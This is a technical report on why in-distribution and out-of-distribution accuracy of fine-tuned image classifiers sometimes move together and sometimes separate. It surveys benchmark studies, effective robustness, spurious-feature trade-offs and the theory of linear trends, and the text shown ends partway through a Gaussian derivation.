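# When in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy separate across fine-tuning runs

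## How accuracy is compared on and off the training distribution

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives on held-out data from the same source as its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on the same task with data from a different source, such as another hospital, a later year or a new round of data collection. OOD accuracy is usually lower. Across many models, the two tend to rise together, closely enough that people use ID accuracy to predict OOD accuracy. This prediction is less reliable among copies of one model fine-tuned on the same task, which can have similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy.

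Most of these models are trained in two stages. Pretraining adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit a large general collection of images or text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the usual workflow in applied computer vision, where practitioners take a network with public weights and adapt it to their own data, sometimes with as few as ten examples per class. They can update every weight or only those in the last layer, called the head, which turns the network's internal features into a label. Training a new linear head while keeping the other weights fixed is called linear probing.

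A run is a single fine-tuning of a model with fixed data and settings. Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses beforehand, including the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, and the number of epochs, or complete passes through the training data. A random seed determines the outcome of the random choices, typically the starting weights of the new head and the order of the training examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in a run, so a single run can produce several models to test.

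Developers choose among checkpoints and hyperparameters using a validation set of labelled examples held out from training. These examples normally come from the same source as the training data, so validation accuracy is a form of in-distribution (ID) accuracy. It does not directly measure how well a model performs under distribution shift, when the test data follow a different distribution from the training data.

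### The test pairs

Measuring the effect of a distribution shift requires two test sets for the same task. Two of the most common pairs come from attempts to build a new test set with no shift from the original. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small images in ten classes. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) introduced a new test set for it, now known as CIFAR-10.1, with 2,000 images from the archive that had supplied the original. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, with 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr. The upload dates were close to those of the original images, and crowd workers were given the original labelling instructions.

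Every model that Recht and colleagues tested lost accuracy on their new test sets, between 3 and 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet. The 95% confidence intervals were only about one point either way, so sampling error cannot explain the losses. Small decisions about which images to keep had a large effect. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original ImageNet test set when they matched the new photographs to the old ones by how often crowd workers had accepted them, but 2.1 points higher when they kept the photographs that workers accepted most often. Both versions had correct labels and came from the same pool of candidates.

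The other three pairs come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. Camelyon17 contains small patches cut from slides of lymph-node tissue at five Dutch hospitals. iWildCam contains photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images from different years and regions.

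| Pair | Task | ID data | OOD data | Example scores, ID then OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | Name the object in a photograph | Original validation set | New photographs, same procedure | 78.3%, 67.0% (ResNet-152) |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | Name the object in a tiny image | Original test set | New images, same archive | 95.9%, 89.7% (Wide ResNet-28-10) |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue | Three training hospitals | A hospital absent from training | 93.2%, 70.3% |
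| iWildCam | Identify the animal species | Camera traps in the training set | New camera traps | 47.0, 31.0 (macro F1) |
| FMoW | Classify buildings and land use | Images from before 2013 | Images from 2016 onward | 48.6%, 32.3% (worst region) |

The last two rows use stricter measures than plain accuracy. Macro F1 combines the rates of false alarms and misses for each species, then weights rare and common species equally. Worst-region accuracy is the accuracy in the part of the world where the model does worst.

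A gap in accuracy between two test sets reflects both the distribution shift and any difference in difficulty. Wheat heads are harder to count where wheat grows densely, whatever data a model has seen. When they have enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to measure ID accuracy on the test distribution, after training on a mixture that includes some of it. The ID score for FMoW in the table comes from such a comparison. On Camelyon17, they moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, and average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The scores varied a good deal between seeds, but the nine test slides were no easier than before, so the size of the gain suggests that much of the original drop in accuracy came from unfamiliar slides. For the question of whether validation accuracy can predict OOD accuracy, the relevant ID accuracy is the simpler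 kind, measured on held-out data from the training source.

### One point per model

Researchers plot many models together to judge whether one does better or worse under shift than expected, because a single pair of scores can't show this. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one distribution while varying the architecture, training-set size, optimization method and seed. They tested each model on both distributions and plotted ID accuracy on the horizontal axis against OOD accuracy on the vertical. Each point was one model, not an average over seeds. For many pairs of test sets, though not all, the points fell close to a single rising line.

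The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a straight line in plain percentages must break down somewhere. The one that Recht and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 multiplies the original accuracy by 1.69 and subtracts 72.7 points, which would give any model below 43% a negative score on the new test set. The usual remedy is to stretch both axes with one of two functions of the accuracy α:

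logit(α) = log(α / (1 − α))

probit(α) = Φ⁻¹(α)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹ and the logit both map 0% to minus infinity, 50% to zero and 100% to plus infinity, and both stretch differences near 0% and 100%. On the logit scale, going from 95% to 96% is as large a step as going from 50% to about 56%, which fits the common experience that the last few errors are the hardest to remove.

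The choice between probit and logit scaling matters little. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) compares the fits by R², the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, R² was 0.984 with plain percentages, 0.995 with probit and 0.996 with logit. The plain fit is already good over the range where most models lie, and rescaling mainly helps with very weak and very strong models.

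### Effective robustness

Ranking models by OOD accuracy alone can be misleading. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% under shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two test sets, while the first model's drops by five. The second model's advantage under shift may come entirely from its higher accuracy on the standard test set.

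Their solution was to measure each model against the fitted line. Let acc_in(f) and acc_out(f) be the ID and OOD accuracies of a model f, and let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the line gives for an ID accuracy of x. The effective robustness of the model is then

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)).

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and a model above it has a positive value. Taori and colleagues obtained β for ImageNet using only the 78 "standard" models, those trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set without any technique meant to improve robustness.

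The fit that Andreassen and colleagues published for ImageNet and ImageNetV2 has a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896 on the logit scale. A model with an ID accuracy of 75% has odds of 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.099. Multiplying by 0.9225 and subtracting 0.4896 gives 0.524, which converts back to an expected OOD accuracy of about 62.8%. If the model reaches 66%, its effective robustness is about 3.2 percentage points. The expected drop of about 12 points from ID to OOD accuracy agrees with the figure that *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) gives for most current ImageNet models.

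An effective robustness of 3.2 points would be large for this test pair. Most of the fully trained models that Taori and colleagues examined were within a point of zero, and a ResNet-152 trained on data from 11,000 ImageNet classes stood out at 2.1 points. With 10,000 test images, a half-point difference for one model could easily be noise.

High effective robustness does not by itself make a model useful, because a change to training could lift the model further above the line while lowering both its in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore paired the measure with relative robustness, the difference in OOD accuracy between a model with the change and the same model without it. For example, adversarial training exposes a network to deliberately misleading images. On a test of consistency across video frames, networks trained this way had an average effective robustness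 of 6.7 points. But for one common architecture, their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, meaning that the technique made those networks less accurate on the shifted frames on average.

The value of ρ also depends on which models define the line. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses models trained from scratch on the task data, so effective robustness measures what pretraining adds. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out another assumption, that one ID test set suits every model. This assumption is a problem when models were trained on different images. It matters less for fine-tuned copies of one network, which share their pretraining and task data. Even for these copies, values from studies with different baselines are not directly comparable.

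The ID accuracies of fine-tuned copies often cluster near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to fit a line relating OOD accuracy to ID accuracy. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which pretrained models that classify blood cells all had ID accuracies between 98% and 99.7%. Such a narrow range barely constrains the line's slope, and ranking the models by their distance from the line gave nearly the same order as ranking them by OOD accuracy. When the range is this narrow, it is better to compare OOD accuracies directly or to use a line fitted to a wider set of models.

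### Three meanings of decoupling

People mean quite different things when they say ID and OOD accuracy are "decoupling." The ImageNet line, with invented scores for the models, illustrates the differences.

Suppose two fine-tuning runs both reach 75% ID accuracy, but one has 66% OOD accuracy and the other 60%. Miller and colleagues found a much larger spread on Camelyon17, where models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracy ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The usual explanation is underspecification, meaning that several solutions fit the training and validation data equally well but behave differently under shift. When there is such a spread, validation accuracy can't be used to identify the runs with better OOD accuracy, but improving OOD accuracy doesn't require giving up ID accuracy.

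If the run with 66% OOD accuracy continues training and reaches 85% ID and 75.2% OOD accuracy, its OOD accuracy rises by more than nine points. But the line gives 75.2% for any model with 85% ID accuracy, so the run's effective robustness falls from 3.2 points to zero. Andreassen and colleagues observed pretrained image models losing effective robustness during fine-tuning while both accuracies still rose. Stopping early would have preserved the model's advantage over ordinary models of the same ID accuracy, but left it less accurate on both test sets.

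If the same run then moves to 86% ID and 73% OOD, it has entered an absolute trade-off, in which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) attributes such cases to misspecification, meaning that the solution that is best in distribution is not the best under shift. In the paper's example, a photograph's background goes with one class in the training data and a different class in the test data. The more a model relies on this spurious feature, the better it does on familiar images and the worse it does on shifted ones. An absolute trade-off is the only case in which choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy means passing over a better one for shifted data. OOD forgetting, a fall in OOD accuracy during fine-tuning while ID accuracy holds or rises, includes absolute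 trade-offs within a run.

From here on, this report uses "spread", "loss of effective robustness" and "trade-off" in these separate senses. They can overlap, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Because the baseline line slopes upward, any trade-off also lowers effective robustness, but effective robustness can shrink throughout a run without OOD accuracy ever falling. A spread between the final models of several runs does not show what happened during each run.

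## Surveys of many models and the cases that leave the line

Before 2021, most evidence for a straight line between ID and OOD accuracy came from re-created test sets such as ImageNetV2. Classical theory gave little reason to expect one. Its guarantees limit the gap between a model's two accuracies by a distance d between the training distribution D and the shifted distribution D′:

|acc_in(f) − acc_out(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

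For a large shift, this allows almost any OOD accuracy at a given ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues measured how much models actually vary. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers, and ran about 100,000 evaluations on these and their checkpoints.

### How closely models followed the line

The fits were very tight on most of the shifts they tried. The table gives a selection, with R² measured on the probit scale.

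| ID data | OOD data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-created test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes in ImageNet photographs | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered household objects | The same objects with changed lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
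| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

Older methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as deep networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues also varied model size and optimizer settings, tested networks after every epoch, and trained on subsets of 1% to 80% of the data. These changes moved models along the line but not off it. The same happened on four other shifts, including FMoW. So training a network from scratch for longer on these tasks mostly moved it higher on the same line.

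Pretrained networks behaved less consistently across datasets. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, fine-tuned ImageNet networks had higher in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy than models trained from scratch but stayed on the same line. On iWildCam they followed a different line, and its position seemed to depend on weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. Two fine-tuned versions of one network could therefore differ in effective robustness just because they used different weight decay.

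Miller and colleagues also reported shifts where the linear trend was weak or absent. The wide spread on Camelyon17 remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so differences between seeds cannot explain all of it. ImageNet pretraining did not tighten the relationship. Strong data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images, narrowed the spread without removing it. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide look alike, so a large test set may contain few independent examples. To imitate this, they built CIFAR-10 data from many altered copies of a few images. Building the test set this way increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than building the training set this way.

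The other weak cases came from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Many corruptions gave a good linear fit, but adding independent random noise to each pixel gave an R² of only 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that its values varied together across pixels as they do in the images, R² rose to 0.93. The two kinds of noise were similarly strong, so the size of a shift does not determine whether models will follow a line.

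### Four shapes among fine-tuned models

The survey by Wenzel and colleagues bears more directly on fine-tuning, because every model in it began with pretrained weights. They formed 172 pairs of ID and OOD data from 36 datasets covering ten tasks. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures, varying the learning rate, number of epochs and data augmentation. Some runs updated only the head, and some used very small training sets.

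OOD accuracy rose in line with ID accuracy for only some pairs of training and test data. It did so for networks fine-tuned on clip art and tested on sketches in DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles. Networks fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs in PACS, a similar collection, formed a nearly vertical line, with similar ID accuracies but very different OOD accuracies. Those fine-tuned on DomainNet's infographics and tested on its quick drawings formed a flat line, with OOD accuracy near zero even for the networks with the highest ID accuracy. When the training and test images came from two different camera traps in the wildlife collection Terra Incognita, the points showed no clear trend.

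The vertical line is what the previous section called a spread. In most such cases ID accuracy was close to 100%, but Wenzel and colleagues argue against the explanation that the ID test was simply too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If some networks were simply better, the same architectures should have led under shift on every dataset, but their order looked largely random from one dataset pair to the next.

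They never saw a trend of OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose, and concluded that maximizing ID accuracy is still a good way to raise OOD accuracy. Among the measures available from ID data, including calibration and resistance to adversarial images, ID accuracy was the best predictor of OOD accuracy. Accuracy on other OOD datasets for the same task was an even better predictor, and provided information that ID accuracy did not.

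Improving ID accuracy to raise OOD accuracy is sound advice on average across many datasets, but its value depends on the shape of the plot of OOD against ID accuracy. If the points form a rising line, higher ID accuracy brings higher OOD accuracy. If they form a vertical line, models have little ID accuracy left to gain, and if they form a flat line or a cloud, gains in ID accuracy don't reliably improve OOD accuracy. Critics also object that such surveys sample too narrow a range of models to reveal trade-offs between the two.

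### Curves and reversals within a test set

A test set can show a rising trend overall while some parts of it behave differently. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, examined this by training 500 models on each of six datasets. Each dataset had a majority group that made up about 90% of the training data and a minority group that made up the rest. The OOD test set contained the same groups in equal parts. With a_maj and a_min for a model's accuracy on the two groups, its ID and OOD accuracies are

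acc_in = 0.9 a_maj + 0.1 a_min

acc_out = 0.5 a_maj + 0.5 a_min.

In three of the datasets, the majority group contained a spurious feature, such as indoor backgrounds for most cats and outdoor backgrounds for most dogs. In the other three, the minority group was rare but not defined by a spurious feature. Plotting minority against majority accuracy gave a tight, upward-bending curve that the researchers call a "moon shape". The bend was stronger in the datasets with spurious features, and it grew when the researchers strengthened the spurious correlation in a controlled experiment. The curve appeared in both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch.

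In some parts of these curves, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy. If majority accuracy rises by a points and minority accuracy falls by b points, then by the two equations ID accuracy changes by 0.9a − 0.1b and OOD accuracy by 0.5(a − b). ID accuracy therefore rises while OOD accuracy falls whenever b is between a and 9a. For example, if a model improves from 90% to 94% on the majority but drops from 50% to 42% on the minority, its ID accuracy rises from 86% to 88.8% and its OOD accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. The minority's losses have little effect on ID accuracy because the minority makes up only 10% of the validation set.

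The task does not require the curve to bend. Randomly choosing which of two models classifies each image could produce any point on the straight line between them, depending on the odds used. Yet the trained models lay well away from such lines. The bend also matters for methods that estimate OOD accuracy from the agreement between models, which overestimated it when spurious correlations were present.

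In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) plotted the probability of a correct answer on each individual image against the models' overall accuracy. Models with higher overall accuracy did better on many images but worse on others. The researchers collected images on which the more accurate models did worse into a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg.

A wrong label would produce the same pattern, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong for it. To remove mislabeled images, Kaplun and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, on CIFAR-10. They kept only the CINIC-10 test images whose labels matched its predictions. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks, scored each image by how much accuracy on it fell as overall accuracy rose, and took the 100 highest-scoring images in each of the ten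 classes.

As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. The researchers had used ResNet-18 to choose the images, so that model was bound to show some decline. But DenseNet-121, a different architecture that was not used in the selection, showed the same pattern. The models of different accuracy came from different stages of training, so the decline occurs during training as well as across finished models.

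Pretraining restored the rising trend. The fine-tuned CLIP model is weak evidence for this, because the filter guaranteed it a score of 100%. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet are better evidence, although CINIC-10 contains ImageNet photographs and the networks may have been pretrained on some of these. CIFAR-10-Neg shows that a correctly labelled test set can reverse the trend for networks trained from scratch. Since the researchers picked its images for that purpose, it provides little evidence of how often natural shifts do so.

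### Searching benchmarks for reversed trends

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for reversed trends inside existing benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, starts with a large set of models trained on the same ID data. It uses each model's ID accuracy and a table Z, in which Z_ij is 1 if model i classifies OOD example j correctly and 0 otherwise. A selection s assigns 1 to each chosen example and 0 to the others. If it contains S examples, the OOD accuracy of model i on them is

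acc_out,i(s) = (1/S) Σ_j Z_ij s_j.

The goal is to find the S examples for which the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is as low as possible. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and minimizes

corr(acc_in, acc_out(s)) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)².

corr is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, and both accuracies are on the probit scale. The last term keeps the total selection close to S. An optimizer repeatedly adjusts the values of s to lower the whole expression, until most are near 0 or 1. The models and their ID accuracies stay fixed, and only the choice of test examples changes.

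Salaudeen and colleagues applied this to six benchmarks, with 710 to 4,200 models for each. The chest X-ray task was to detect any abnormal finding, with training data from four collections and OOD data from a fifth. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and VLCS contains photographs of objects from four sources. The researchers treated two Camelyon17 hospitals as separate OOD sets. For each case, the table shows the largest subset with a reported correlation of −0.3 or lower. It also gives the Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the models and is less sensitive to outliers.

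| OOD data | Full set | Largest subset | Pearson, full set | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
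| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Smaller subsets often gave stronger reversals. With 30,000 chest X-rays, 42% of the full set, the correlation was −0.99.

The high correlations on the full Camelyon17 sets can be consistent with the absence of a line in the earlier survey by Miller and colleagues. A set of models that runs from very weak to very strong can have a high Pearson correlation even if the strongest models differ widely under shift. For hospital 5, the Spearman correlation on the full set was only 0.48, which fits this explanation. A correlation across all models can therefore hide variation that someone choosing among good models needs to know about.

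### Whether the selection creates the trend

Searching thousands of examples for a subset with a negative correlation could find one by chance. Some weak models will happen to classify certain difficult images correctly, and a subset made of those images will favour the weak models. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to select the examples and 20% to tune the method, then calculated the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. Lucky guesses by the models used for selection would not recur in the final 20%, so this kind of chance cannot explain the strong reversals.

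The held-out models could still resemble the others too closely, since a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 may make similar mistakes. So the researchers repeated the test and kept entire architecture families apart. The strength of the correlations changed, but the researchers report the same overall conclusion and give the chest X-rays as an example.

They also compared OODSelect with simpler ways of choosing examples. Random subsets usually kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. Subsets of the examples that models most often misclassified usually had correlations near zero, though some for hospital 5 were clearly negative. Subsets of the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP, often had positive correlations. General difficulty or unfamiliarity therefore does not explain most of the reversals.

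Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions hold with Spearman correlations, which are less sensitive to outliers, and for chest X-rays and CivilComments they clearly do. For the largest subsets from PACS and hospital 5, however, the Spearman correlation is positive, with a standard error of 0.19. A few models with unusual scores may explain the negative Pearson values there. The largest hospital 5 subset with a clearly negative Spearman correlation has 15,000 patches, about 10% of the full set.

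A negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on a subset can come from a small part of that subset. Suppose that better models do worse on a core of 1,000 images, and that someone adds 9,000 images that every model gets right. The correlation, computed on plain percentages, stays exactly the same because the extra images raise every model's count of correct answers by the same amount. So a negative correlation on 77% of the chest X-rays does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of them. It also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost, since a correlation measures how regular a trend is, not how steep.

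Incorrect labels are another possible cause. OODSelect has no filter like the one Kaplun and colleagues used, and the comparison with the hardest examples cannot fully replace it, because an image that every model gets wrong gives a correlation of zero, while a mislabelled image that only the better models get "wrong" gives a negative one.

Some evidence suggests that the subsets have a meaningful structure. Subsets of different sizes, each selected separately, overlapped more than random ones would. In the chest X-rays, 39% of patients in the subset had no finding, against 38% in the full set, so the method had not simply picked one class. A label for less common conditions of the lung lining was more frequent in the subset, at 68% against 61%. But most of the benchmarks have no such records, and automatic image descriptions did not give consistent explanations. OODSelect shows that trends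 differ within these test sets in a way that carries over to new models, but it does not establish that a spurious feature caused every reversal. It also doesn't provide a rule for recognizing the affected cases at another hospital.

### Whether the benchmarks test for spurious features

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks often show a rising line because most of their shifts leave the spurious features useful. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on such features, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, in which the link between a spurious feature and the label reverses under shift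 or becomes much weaker relative to the noise.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem using the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition, and a model learned to use the tube as a cue. Testing the model at a second hospital might not expose the mistake, because if that hospital's images also came mostly from treated patients, the tube would raise accuracy there too. A test on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis, would expose it.

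Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from WILDS and DomainBed, another collection of benchmarks, and found that most showed accuracy on the line. They call such datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious features, meaning that ID and OOD accuracy do not conflict on them. The previous section used "misspecification" in nearly the opposite sense.

Their argument supports treating a rising line as a warning that a benchmark may not test for spurious features. But a line can disappear even when the shift does not change a spurious feature, as it did with random pixel noise on CIFAR-10, so a benchmark without a line still needs a separate check that its shift changes one.

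The argument also points to a second explanation for the absence of falling lines among the 172 pairs. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that trade-offs may be uncommon in test sets that nobody chose adversarially. But trade-offs may also be missing because benchmark builders rarely included shifts that reverse a spurious feature. The scatter plots are consistent with both explanations. Deciding between them requires knowing which shifts models meet in use, and public benchmarks are not a representative sample of those shifts.

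### From many architectures to one model

Even where a survey finds an excellent fit, the line may be of little use for comparing fine-tuned versions of one model. One reason is the range of accuracies. Suppose the scatter around a line stays the same, but the spread of ID accuracies on the rescaled axis shrinks to a fraction k of its size in the survey. The new R² is then

k² / (k² + (1 − R²)/R²).

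The FMoW line had an R² of 0.984. For a group of models whose ID accuracies are spread a tenth as widely, the formula gives an R² of 0.38. The line would explain less than half of the variation in their OOD accuracy, even if neither the distribution shift nor the models' behaviour changed.

The direction of a trend can also differ between a whole survey and a single architecture. For example, fine-tuned versions of one network might go from 80% ID and 60% OOD accuracy to 82% and 58%, while versions of a stronger network go from 90% and 72% to 92% and 70%. Across all four points, OOD accuracy would tend to rise with ID accuracy, even though it falls within each network. Differences between architectures do produce a rising pattern in the survey by Wenzel and colleagues. Averaged over the datasets, DenseNet-169 had error rates of 14.5% ID and 44.3% OOD, while DeiT, a vision transformer, had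 10.1% and 36.4%. Their developers had also pretrained them differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, still less that of fine-tuning.

Most surveys also provide little information about what happens during a fine-tuning run. Liang and colleagues compared different models at fixed numbers of epochs and left tracking a single model to other work. Miller and colleagues did test networks after every epoch, but their finding that training moves a network along the line came from networks trained from scratch. A pretrained network can start above that line and move towards it during fine-tuning.

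Surveys also don't usually separate the effect of the random seed from that of the architecture and settings. The ten-run averages on Camelyon17 show that some of the spread comes from differences between types of model, but not how far apart the ten runs of any one type were. Measuring that requires repeated runs with the same architecture, pretrained weights, data and settings.

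## Theory of why the two accuracies move together or separate

Two models differ in accuracy only because of the examples that one of them classifies correctly and the other does not. For any models f and g, on any distribution,

acc(g) − acc(f) = P(only g is right) − P(only f is right).

The difference in accuracy between two models, f and g, depends only on the examples that exactly one of them gets right. If g is more accurate in distribution, it will also be more accurate under shift unless the shift makes the examples that only f gets right more common than those that only g gets right. Theories of why the two accuracies fall on a straight line describe shifts that roughly preserve the balance between these two groups, while theories of trade-offs describe shifts that reverse which group is larger.

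### Dominance and closeness

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive the line from two conditions. One concerns how similar the models are. The dominance probability of a pair of models is the probability that the less accurate model is right on an ID example and the more accurate one is wrong. If two models with 70% and 80% accuracy made mistakes independently, this probability would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 0.05 for most pairs. Mania and Sra call models ordered when it is zero for every pair, because each model is then right on every example that a less accurate one gets right.

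The other condition, distributional closeness, limits how much the shift can change the frequency of certain groups of examples. Any three models divide the data into eight groups, according to which of the three are right. The groups on which all three are right or all three are wrong affect the three accuracies equally, so they do not matter for whether the points line up. For each of the other six groups, let p be its share of the ID data and q its share of the OOD data. The two distributions are close if

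(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂.

The δ terms allow each share to change in proportion to its size, and the ν terms allow a small additional change. The images may look very different, as long as these six shares stay within the limits.

Suppose three ordered models have rising ID accuracy and, for simplicity, ν₁ and ν₂ are zero. The models then differ on just two groups of ID examples. Only the weakest model fails on group A, and only the strongest succeeds on group B. ID accuracy therefore rises by p_A from the weakest model to the middle one, and by p_B from the middle one to the strongest. Groups that are empty in the ID data stay empty under the shift, so the corresponding gains in OOD accuracy are q_A and q_B.

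On a plot of OOD against ID accuracy, the two segments joining the three points have slopes q_A/p_A and q_B/p_B. Closeness keeps both slopes between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂, so the path cannot bend much at the middle point. The vertical distance from that point to the line through the other two is

|q_B p_A − q_A p_B| / (p_A + p_B) ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂) p_A p_B / (p_A + p_B).

For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Mania and Sra estimated δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. For three ordered models with 60%, 70% and 80% ID accuracy, the formula puts the middle model at most 3.5 percentage points from the line through the other two, or 5.5 points with the ν terms included. Moving the line halfway towards the middle model halves the largest error. When Mania and Sra allowed dominance probabilities of up to 0.05, a numerical search gave a limit of 8.4 points, or 4.2 after the same adjustment. Among real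 models, the largest deviation from a straight line was 4.4 points, with accuracies plotted as plain percentages.

Neither condition alone is enough to keep the models on a line. If nothing limited the shift, three ordered models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could have OOD accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90%, which would put the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two. Conversely, Mania and Sra constructed three models with the same ID accuracies but independent mistakes, under a shift no larger than the one measured for ImageNetV2. The models' OOD accuracies were 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which put the middle model 16.3 points below the line.

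The conditions are sufficient for a line but not necessary. Mania and Sra left out a 67th ImageNet model, an older kind of image classifier, because the shares of some groups it defines changed too much, but it was still close to the line. The models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 also follow a line, even though the closeness condition needed δ₂ = 1.7, which makes the formula nearly useless. Mania and Sra point out that only rare groups need this large value, and that the argument can tolerate some violations.

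The same reasoning shows that Camelyon17 is unusual. If two models each have 95% ID accuracy, each can be right where the other is wrong on at most 5% of the ID data. If their OOD accuracies are 95% and 50%, the examples that only the better model gets right must make up at least 45% of the OOD data, which is at least nine times their share of the ID data. Under the limits measured between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a group with a 5% share could have grown to at most about 7.7%. High ID accuracy nearly guarantees a low dominance probability, so whether the two accuracies move together across fine-tuned runs depends mainly on closeness.

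However, closeness is hard to use for predicting OOD accuracy, because measuring it requires labelled OOD data, and anyone with such data can measure OOD accuracy directly. Closeness also depends on the models being compared, since a new model defines new groups. Mania and Sra suspected that CLIP, the model pretrained on images and captions, was unusually robust on ImageNetV2 because its mistakes differed from those of earlier models, but they did not test this. They also could not explain why most image classifiers make such similar mistakes.

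### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a more specific theory, which also explains why the line is straight on the probit scale. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is a vector with d entries, equal to y times a fixed vector m plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy satisfies

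probit(acc_in) = θ·m / (σ‖θ‖).

The shift replaces m with a·m + b·u, where u is a random direction of length 1, and replaces σ with c·σ. Substituting these into the same formula gives

probit(acc_out) = (a/c) · probit(acc_in) + (b/(cσ)) · (θ·u / ‖θ‖).

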